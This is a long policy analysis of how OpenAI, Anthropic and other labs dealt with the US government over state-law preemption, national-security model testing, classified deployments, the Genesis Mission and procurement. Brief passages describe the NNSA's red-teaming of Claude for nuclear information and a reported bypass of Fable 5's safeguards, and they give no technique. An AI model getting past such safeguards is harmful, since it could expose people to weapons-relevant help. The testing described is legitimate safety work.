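The AI Action Plan, released three weeks after the Senate vote, took a cautious approach to state AI laws. It recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, but accepted that the federal government should not interfere with states that pass "prudent laws" which don't unduly restrict innovation. It also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. OpenAI therefore got something close to the testing body it had sought, but only the funding recommendation on preemption.

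Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language, which House leaders hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. The final bill left it out.

Trump then acted without Congress. In his executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state AI rules, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill.

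An order like this can pressure states, but it can't repeal their laws. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. State politicians understood this. Axios' *AI+ Government* found that local lawmakers of both parties had no plans to stop passing AI laws. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to bar the administration from spending federal money to carry out the order.

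### The laws the labs still face

Three large states have meanwhile regulated frontier developers directly. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe these states' main requirements.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report safety incidents within 15 days |
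| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's and California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws cover the subject on which OpenAI most wanted relief, but they form a much smaller patchwork than the figure of 781 bills suggests. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it excludes most start-ups. A large lab could probably satisfy all three states by publishing one framework, reporting incidents within New York's 72 hours, and paying for the audit that Illinois requires. It would still face three sets of definitions and three enforcers, and a fourth state could add a duty that was harder to reconcile with the others.

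The growth of state requirements is more worrying for a lab than the present burden. Illinois added audits within a year of California's law taking effect. Each state's law gives the next state a text to start from, and a lab that expects this to continue has more reason to want preemption in 2026 than it had when OpenAI made its offer.

### How testing became harder to refuse

The security cooperation in OpenAI's proposed trade went ahead without the relief from state laws. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards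 reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Staff from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. For about four weeks, CAISI looked much like the front door OpenAI had asked for.

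Then, on June 2, Trump signed the order on frontier models, which created the voluntary 30-day route for government access and gave other agencies the lead. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models." The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency design the framework under which labs hand over those models. They consult several offices, including the Commerce Department.

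The labs did get some of what they wanted in the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry pushed for 14 days, and the final order set the limit at 30. The order's confidentiality terms and its rejection of licensing also suited the labs.

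Labs cannot sue to enforce these protections, because the order's closing provisions rule out any claim against the government based on the order. If the NSA kept a model for 60 days, for example, the lab could not go to court to enforce the 30-day limit. A lab would also have difficulty disputing the NSA's decision to cover its model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centers, which take no money from the developers, assess the tests.

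Ten days after the signing, following the report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on use by foreigners, but according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality.

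OpenAI followed on June 26, releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the program is voluntary "in name only." *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of the political spectrum, reached much the same view on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

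Just Security had argued that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That is probably right about a formal licensing rule, but export controls rest on powers that Congress granted long ago, and officials may not need a formal rule if labs agree to their requests. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind when it agreed. The timing makes this plausible, but no account of OpenAI's deliberations confirms it, and a company might also delay a release because it shares the government's concern. Whatever OpenAI's motive, a lab that refuses a request now has to consider that the government has shut down a competitor's models.

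OpenAI had wanted the department that imposed the export controls to be its main point of contact with the government. This suggests that good relations with one office offer little protection from the rest of the government. It doesn't mean that voluntary testing exposed Anthropic to the controls, since the concern about Fable 5 reportedly reached officials through Amazon.

The rules of the new framework remain secret. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the document, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that it had not disclosed the text, the testing metrics, or when companies would begin using the framework. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and whether participating labs could share models with foreign governments. Conner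 also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot compare what the labs agreed to with what OpenAI had offered.

In public, the administration kept to self-regulation. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path to self-regulation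 but warned that it left other questions open. One of those questions is state law, which a voluntary pledge cannot override.

The pledge also did not protect the labs from other federal agencies. In mid-October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had been investigating both companies since the summer for possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company that people at other AI firms had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

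The FTC relies on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so preempting state law would not have stopped it. The liability protections that OpenAI requested in March 2025 might have helped, depending on how Congress wrote them. Without them, a lab has to hand over the same kind of safety information that OpenAI had hoped to trade for legal relief.

### Preemption at the end of 2026

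In 2026, members of Congress proposed requiring much more of the labs than OpenAI had offered. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) adds that the draft would write existing federal AI programs into law.

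The draft traded security cooperation for relief from state law, as OpenAI had wanted, but the cooperation was compulsory and the relief was temporary. Critics still thought the labs were getting too much. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI."

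On July 23, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a fellow Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors present the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Its main requirements closely resemble those of the three state laws, so a lab that supported it would gain uniform rules but give up most of its hope of avoiding those requirements.

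As of early December 2026, neither proposal has become law, and no federal statute preempts the states' frontier AI laws. California's law is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect within weeks, and New York has opened registration for the developers its law covers. The December 2025 order still exposes states to lawsuits and financial pressure, which they can resist in court.

The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, although a federal standard and tougher oversight may follow. A Democratic Congress could still agree to preempt state law, but it would probably demand binding duties in return, and Trump would have to sign the bill. The labs would enter that negotiation having already given the government the access that OpenAI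 once offered in exchange for relief from state laws.

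## Clearances, threat intelligence and models for classified work

In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the government for lasting ties with the military and intelligence agencies, as well as a testing program. These ties would let the labs' staff see classified information and let officials use the labs' models on it. The executive branch could grant most of these requests without Congress, so they were easier to obtain than preemption. Some also involved larger concessions by the labs than testing did, because a lab that puts its model on a classified government computer may be unable to get it back.

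### What classified work requires

An engineer who works with classified information needs a personal clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. The engineer's employer needs a facility clearance, which is government approval for a company to handle classified work. The computers need separate approval. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a lab can't serve a model to them from its ordinary data centers. Someone has to install a copy of the weights on machines inside the network.

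Those machines may belong to the government or to a cloud company that works for it. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear information. Such a cloud could host models from several labs, which would make it easier for an agency to replace one with another.

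Information can also pass from the agencies to the company. For instance, a cleared security team could read a classified warning that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal the company's model weights.

A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a facility clearance and show that the work requires access to classified information. Officials then examine who owns and controls the company, and a lab that has raised billions of dollars from investors around the world may have to answer many questions. Senior managers must obtain personal clearances, and the company has to appoint people to run its security program. The process may also be circular for a newcomer, because an agency can't sponsor a lab without having classified work for it to do, and the lab can't see enough of the agency's problems to propose any.

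OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the clearance process "can take a year or longer." In the meantime, a lab can reach classified users through a cleared partner, but OpenAI argued that labs needed their own clearances to work directly with security agencies. It also said that security approval for ordinary cloud products took 12 to 18 months, and suggested that a facility clearance should count toward faster approval. This would have helped OpenAI sell to agencies that don't handle classified information.

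### What the two labs requested

OpenAI asked mainly for the means to do classified work. It wanted the government to fund models trained on classified data for jobs with no commercial market, such as satellite image analysis or classified nuclear tasks. It thought this would probably require agencies to hold the models' weights on their own premises. It also wanted the government to secure the computing power immediately, so that companies could buy chips and start building.

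In its January blueprint, OpenAI had already asked for access to classified computing clusters, where companies could test their models' risks and safeguards. It also proposed that AI companies form a consortium to work out best practices for dealing with security agencies. The consortium would decide which of the industry's requests to press first, and help agencies adopt AI in ways that fit both American policy and the companies' own.

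Anthropic was more concerned with theft. In its March submission, it argued that losing a single frontier model could badly damage the system of export controls, because the thief would get a model trained on chips that the United States refuses to sell. It asked for classified and unclassified channels between labs and the intelligence agencies, modeled on the centers through which companies in critical industries share reports of cyberattacks. It also wanted labs to work with American intelligence and its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to monitor adversaries' AI.

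Its other requests included faster clearances for industry staff and new NIST standards for the cyber and physical security of the computing clusters that train and run models, and for keeping weights encrypted even while a model is running. Anthropic also wanted the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security highly autonomous models might need. But the two labs' interests overlapped. Anthropic also urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, and OpenAI wanted classified intelligence about threats to its models.

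| Request | Who asked | What the lab gains | What the state gains | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster facility clearances | OpenAI | Direct work with security agencies | More companies able to do classified work | Yes, and the state can do so against the lab's wishes |
| Faster personal clearances | Anthropic | Staff who can read warnings and attend secret meetings | Expert advice on secret problems | Yes, though staff must still keep the secrets they learned |
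| Threat intelligence | Both | Earlier warning of theft and misuse | Reports of what foreign users try to do with the models | Sharing can stop, but neither side can take back what it has shared |
| Access to classified computing | OpenAI | A place to test for dangers too secret for its own machines | Knowledge of what the models can do | Mostly, if the lab can remove its model |
| Custom models trained on classified data | OpenAI | Funding, computing power and experience that rivals lack | A model suited to its missions, on its own machines | Hardly, since the state can keep a working copy |
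| Monitoring with Five Eyes partners | Anthropic | A better view of foreign competitors | Technical help in judging foreign models | Yes |
| Security standards for AI computing sites | Anthropic | Guidance on protecting its weights, and an advantage if it meets the standards early | Models that are harder to steal | The state can repeal a standard, but the lab can't recover what it spent |
| Industry consortium | OpenAI | A common voice and shared experience | One body to consult | Yes, members can leave |

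The AI Action Plan of July 2025 took up some of these ideas. It called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers and for a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies would share information about threats to AI security. Both proposals are closer to Anthropic's requests than to OpenAI's, and neither requires a lab to give up much.

### Influence and its cost

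Clearances could let a lab take part when officials decide how to treat its technology. Suppose an agency wants to delay a model because of secret intelligence about foreign hackers. A lab with no cleared staff has to accept the agency's word or refuse to delay. If its staff can read the intelligence, they may find that the danger is smaller than officials think, or suggest a safeguard that makes the delay unnecessary. Cleared staff would also hear about new demands earlier, while officials were still willing to change them.

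A lab can hire people who already know how these decisions work. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an eleven-member advisory council of former senators and senior defense, intelligence and energy officials, including Roy Blunt, a Republican who had served on the Senate intelligence committee. The council would help find national security uses for Anthropic's models and deepen its partnerships with the government.

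This influence lasts only as long as officials want it to. The state can shut a lab out of classified meetings, and secrecy rules may prevent the lab from explaining its side of a dispute to the public or Congress. Officials also learn how the technology works from these meetings.

A custom model would do much more to help the state manage without the lab. If the lab and the agency fell out before such a project, the agency would have to start again with another supplier. If they fell out afterward, the agency would still have a working model on its own machines, staff who knew how to run it, and classified training data that it could use to adapt a rival's model. A contract could require the agency to delete the weights, but the lab could check this only if the agency let the lab's staff in.

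Holding the weights also affects who controls day-to-day use. When a customer reaches a model through the lab's own servers, the lab can look for misuse and cut off access. On a closed government network, it can do neither unless the customer agrees. A lab that deployed a model on such a network would therefore give up its best means of enforcing limits on military use, and would have to rely on the contract, limits trained into the model, or its own cleared staff.

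The agency's copy would still go out of date, so a lab could protect itself by supplying a model for a fixed period and making updates depend on whether the agency kept its side of the deal. That protection would disappear if a competitor offered an equally good replacement.

OpenAI's consortium might have made it harder for an agency to play competing labs off against each other, because the labs could have compared their experience. But the blueprint described only a body for sharing good practice. If the members had agreed on which terms to refuse, they might also have run into antitrust law.

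### OpenAI's models at the nuclear weapons laboratories

OpenAI began working with the national laboratories, the Energy Department's 17 research centers, before Trump won the 2024 election. A timeline from OpenAI starts on October 16, 2024, when Los Alamos National Laboratory published a report on o1-preview, the company's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers from Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore visited the company two weeks later.

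On January 30, 2025, ten days after Trump's inauguration, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced an agreement with the laboratories. Under it, OpenAI and Microsoft would install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI was presenting the deal as part of an effort to work with the new administration. The earlier visits suggest that politics affected the announcement more than the decision to cooperate.

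Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to move its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia, the two other laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. By August 28, 2025, Venado was on the classified network and running o3, a newer OpenAI model, for national security research, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). That was seven months after the announcement, less time than OpenAI said a facility clearance could take. Using a government site probably helped, because OpenAI did not have to prepare its own secure premises for the model.

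The Venado deployment gave OpenAI part of what it had requested in March 2025. The government was running o3's weights on its own premises, for users who handle some of the country's most closely guarded secrets. But OpenAI already sold o3 to the public, so the arrangement was still some way from a custom model trained on classified data. In December 2025, the Energy Department was gathering ideas for what it called "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security," according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, which suggests that it was still deciding what it wanted from companies.

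The installation also illustrates how much independence a copy of the weights gives the state. If OpenAI had withdrawn in August 2025, Los Alamos could in principle have kept using o3. But ten months later o3 would have been far behind GPT-5.6, and Los Alamos would have needed a newer model from OpenAI or a competitor.

### Anthropic's work for the NNSA and other security agencies

Anthropic's cooperation with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began even earlier, in April 2024 under President Biden, when the agency started trying to make Claude 3 Sonnet reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon for the work. The NNSA went on to test the newer Claude 3.5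 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025.

Anthropic could hardly have tested its models for nuclear risks alone. A tester has to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether an answer would help somebody build one, and much of that knowledge is secret. The company's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* gives this as the reason for the partnership.

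In August 2025, the partners announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and worrying ones. CDO Magazine explains that they built it from the NNSA's list of signs of nuclear risk and tested it on 300 artificial prompts, so they didn't need customers' conversations. It classified 96 percent of the prompts correctly. The test was small, but Anthropic had also begun running the classifier on real Claude conversations and reported that it seemed to work well there.

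This exchange was better for Anthropic than handing over weights would have been. The NNSA got a safeguard on a widely used model in return for expertise that Anthropic could not have bought elsewhere. If the partnership ended, Anthropic could keep using the classifier. The company also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier labs' industry body, so the benefit would not depend on one lab's relations with the government.

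Meanwhile, Anthropic adapted models for classified use. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic had spent more than a year working with the NNSA on ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings. In June 2025, the company announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic said the models refused less often when handling classified material, and that agencies at the highest levels of national security were already using them. Claude Gov came closer than o3 on Venado to the special-purpose models OpenAI had proposed, although adapting a model for classified work doesn't require training it on classified data.

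These ties did not protect Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's products (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The Pentagon dispute, which was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, thus put nearly two years of unrelated nuclear safety work under review.

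Trump gave agencies six months to phase out the products, which suggests that some agencies could not easily stop using them at once. The break was also uneven. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), had reported in June that parts of the NSA were losing access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute. So the agency had still been using one of Anthropic's most capable models more than three months after the president's order.

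### The Genesis Mission

The labs' largest joint project with the government is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, and the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Unlike the state project Aschenbrenner predicted, the Genesis Mission lets the labs stay private, choose whether to take part, and keep developing frontier models for everyone else.

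The order does give the state some means of its own. It requires the energy secretary to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, and use it to train models for particular scientific fields. If this succeeds, scientists will depend less on AI labs for some specialized work. But models for designing materials or fusion reactors would not replace Claude or ChatGPT, so the platform improves the state's fallback much less than a government frontier model would.

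The order left open several terms that matter to the labs. The secretary has to write standard agreements for sharing models and data, and rules on vetting outside partners and meeting classification requirements. He also has to decide who owns inventions from the program, including those from AI-directed experiments. A company that joined early could hope to influence these rules, but the order gives it no right to enforce them against the government.

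In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The agreements initially committed the labs to little. OpenAI described its memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with further agreements possible as projects took shape. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership in which it hoped to give researchers Claude and a team of engineers to build tools for them. It had already introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore.

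The department then set up a Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. By July it included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and charities, according to the Department of Energy (2026). It is the part of the program closest to the consortium OpenAI had proposed, but the government created it, it focuses mainly on science, and the frontier labs are only a few of its many members. This makes it a poor place for the labs to agree on a common position toward the security agencies.

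Even so, the security side of Genesis has grown. More than 15 agencies had joined by July, when the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out the federal commitments. GovCon Wire reports that the Pentagon expected its commitments to grow from over $200 million in fiscal 2026 to at least $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, and that its plans centered on a biosecurity project at Livermore.

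The labs mostly contribute free or discounted use of their products. In *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), published in July, OpenAI promised $4 million worth of its coding tool Codex to about 2,000 researchers, or roughly $2,000 each. It also offered up to $10 million in use of its models for $2.5 million, a 75 percent discount. OpenAI would give selected laboratory leaders early access to new models so they could prepare to use them, and would give some of the laboratories' security researchers its advanced hacking tools for defensive work. Google Cloud (2026) committed $40 million in AI use and cloud credits.

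Much larger pledges followed in October. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that 11 companies, including Anthropic and Google, had promised $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1.5 billion of this and OpenAI pledged $200 million. The companies set the prices of what they are giving away, so the pledges probably cost them much less than these totals suggest.

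An AI lab that expects its bargaining power to grow might offer such discounts, but they are also a common sales tactic. Several AI labs are supplying the same laboratories, so none of these suppliers can count on becoming indispensable.

By October, the Department of Energy had selected 297 projects in the first year of its Genesis Mission, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The program's funding is a source of friction. In an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), its director, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research money to the program.

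Anthropic was a surprising name among the October contributors, since Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its technology less than eight months earlier. Whatever the Energy Department's review concluded, the White House was again willing to announce that the company was contributing tools to federal science. Anthropic had kept or regained a place in civilian research while still fighting the Pentagon's designation, so its refusal to accept military terms did not end all its cooperation with the state.

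## Selling to the government

A state can use the best AI models without owning the companies that make them, by buying access under a contract. The lab keeps its shares, weights and staff. On paper, it also keeps the right to set conditions, because it can refuse to sell without them.

By buying models from a lab, the state avoids the legal and staffing problems of a takeover and still gets better models as the lab trains them. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal for Claude that included "continuous updates" to Anthropic's newest models. Sales can also protect the lab by making nationalization less attractive to officials, since the state would gain little by seizing a company that already supplies what it wants on terms it accepts.

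As a customer, the government can't decide what a lab trains next, stop it from selling to others, or count on the service after the contract ends, as it could if it owned the lab. In their March 2025 submissions, OpenAI and Anthropic argued for faster government purchasing on grounds of efficiency, national security and competition with China. Neither described sales as protection against a takeover. The case that procurement substitutes for ownership therefore rests on the two sides' incentives and on what happened after the government began buying.

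### What the labs wanted to change

OpenAI told the White House that AI use in federal agencies was "unacceptably low" and mostly blamed the government's procedures. It complained most about the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. OpenAI said the process took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for a commercial customer, and that there was no clear evidence that the longer review protected government data any better.

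OpenAI proposed a faster route for companies that met set criteria. Some of the criteria were ordinary security checks, such as an independent audit and a recent attempt by outside testers to break in. Another would have favored frontier labs, because it required a company to have its own model among the top 20 on a recognized evaluation. A small firm that built a secure product on another company's model would not have met that requirement.

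OpenAI wanted agencies to be able to try AI tools on real data under a temporary waiver while the supplier waited for full approval. The supplier would show that it met commercial security standards and accept FedRAMP's continuous monitoring. OpenAI estimated that this would give agencies new AI services about 12 months sooner.

It also asked agencies to buy from frontier labs directly, "not just their legacy IT providers," and suggested "other transaction" agreements, which let an agency negotiate outside most of the usual federal contracting rules. A direct contract would save the lab a middleman's fee. It would also give the lab more control, because the lab could negotiate its conditions with the people who will use the model instead of relying on a contractor to pass them on to the agency.

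Anthropic was more concerned with creating demand. It wanted the administration to find everywhere federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add suitable AI tools. It suggested starting with large programs where the public would notice the difference, such as tax processing and Social Security backlogs. It also wanted the White House budget office to work with Congress to remove obstacles and to include "substantial AI acquisitions" in the President's Budget. Including them would only have been a request to Congress, which decides what agencies may spend.

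Anthropic also wanted the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to recommend changes to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Unlike OpenAI, it asked for some stricter requirements. Agencies would use their purchasing rules to reward suppliers with better security, which would have suited a lab that already spent heavily on it.

Most of the organizations in Just Security's comparison of submissions thought agencies were adopting AI too slowly. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, disagreed and warned that rushing could waste public money on "snake oil" tools. Anthropic's plan was open to this objection because it proposed AI for a huge range of office work before anyone had shown where it would help.

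When the AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic listed several proposals in it that matched its own. The plan told the budget office to address resource and procurement problems, and called for new purchasing standards and more AI in defense. The administration had agreed to make AI easier to buy, but Anthropic's list included no commitment to fund AI purchases in the President's Budget.

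### Faster security reviews

The government did speed up FedRAMP, but it had started before OpenAI asked. By mid-2024, the program had authorized fewer than 350 cloud services in ten years and had more than 75 waiting for review (FedRAMP, 2025). President Biden's White House budget office ordered an overhaul that summer. In spring 2025, FedRAMP launched 20x, a process that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks.

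GSA (2025) reported that by August 2025 a FedRAMP authorization took about five weeks, down from an average of more than a year. FedRAMP had already approved 114 services that fiscal year, more than twice the total for the previous year. Later that month, GSA (2025) announced that it would prioritize AI chatbots for federal workers. This gave frontier labs their own fast route, as OpenAI had proposed, although the government chose different criteria.

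Under FedRAMP's criteria, a company had to keep customers' data separate, offer its product on GSA's purchasing schedule, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. It also had to show demand from at least five large agencies or get a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. The demand requirement gave labs a reason to sign up agencies quickly, which is easy to do with a very low price. FedScoop's sources thought the labs' discounts were meant partly to push officials to approve the tools faster.

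OpenAI was the first company to get this priority, according to a source in FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*. Even so, the approval for ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, came eight months after GSA opened the fast route. The five-week figure probably leaves out much of the work companies do before a review begins.

OpenAI had more to gain from the reform than its main competitors did. By August 2025, the government version of Claude already supported work at FedRAMP's "High" level, which covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Google had High authorization for its cloud products. This may explain why OpenAI wrote at length about FedRAMP and Anthropic hardly discussed it. OpenAI could still sell to agencies before FedRAMP authorized ChatGPT, because an agency can approve a product for its own use. The government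 offered ChatGPT to every agency more than eight months before that authorization.

### The Pentagon's agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO 2025). The labs would develop "agentic" systems for military and administrative work, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The office said the awards would also help the companies understand national security needs.

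An agreement's ceiling is the most the government can spend under it, and the government may spend far less. The contract database HigherGov lists Anthropic's agreement as worth up to $1,999,998, next to a Pentagon announcement valuing it at $200 million. The smaller figure, 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling, is probably closer to what the Pentagon had committed at the start.

Anthropic's award was a two-year "other transaction" agreement for prototypes, the kind of flexible, direct contract that OpenAI had recommended four months earlier. The recommendation may have made little difference, since OpenAI had also praised the Pentagon for already reforming how it bought software. But this type of agreement was valuable to the labs. When a company wins a prototype agreement in open competition and completes the work successfully, federal law lets the Pentagon give it a production contract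 without another competition, and that contract can be much larger.

The Pentagon also got an option, because giving four competing labs the same contract ceiling let it try them all before deciding which to rely on. For about seven months, it also used Anthropic's technology on terms both sides accepted. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the military and other security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations until the end of February 2026, when the relationship broke down over use restrictions. This largely fits the argument for procurement, since during that time the state had the capability without owning any of the company.

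### The dollar offers

Labs competed for civilian agencies' business by charging almost nothing. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. According to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, the previous contract price was $191 per user per year. At that rate, an agency with 10,000 users would have paid about $1.9 million a year.

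Anthropic matched the price six days later and extended the offer to Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. GSA (2025) advertised the xAI deal as its "lowest price and longest duration to date." The table shows the status of these offers as of late November 2026, based on *Buy SI*, GSA's price list for what it now calls "super intelligence."

| Lab | Price in 2025 | Terms in late November 2026 |
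|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Google | 47 cents per agency | The same price until the end of February 2027 |
| xAI | 42 cents per agency until March 2027 | The same |

The original fees brought the labs almost no income. A GSA official told FedScoop in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders under the AI offers. If each order cost a dollar, the labs received about $120 in total.

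A more plausible aim was to get federal employees used to the products. OpenAI supplied training and a community where government users could learn from each other, and Anthropic promised technical help fitting Claude into agencies' work. An employee who has spent a year building prompts and routines around one chatbot may not want to start again with another. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* called this "behavioral dependency" and reported that it might lock workers in when the offers expired.

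The labs could also learn what agencies need, even without training models on government documents. Their support staff see which tasks officials struggle with, which records are hard for a model to read, and which approvals cause delays. A lab that knows an agency's problems can design a better product for it and will probably write a stronger bid when the agency holds a competition.

Federal purchasing rules have long discouraged this kind of pricing. They define "buying-in" as offering a price below expected costs in the hope of recovering the loss through later changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. One standard protection is to agree on future prices at the outset. OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies a very low price for the first year but did not set the price after that, and a GSA official acknowledged that prices would "eventually increase."

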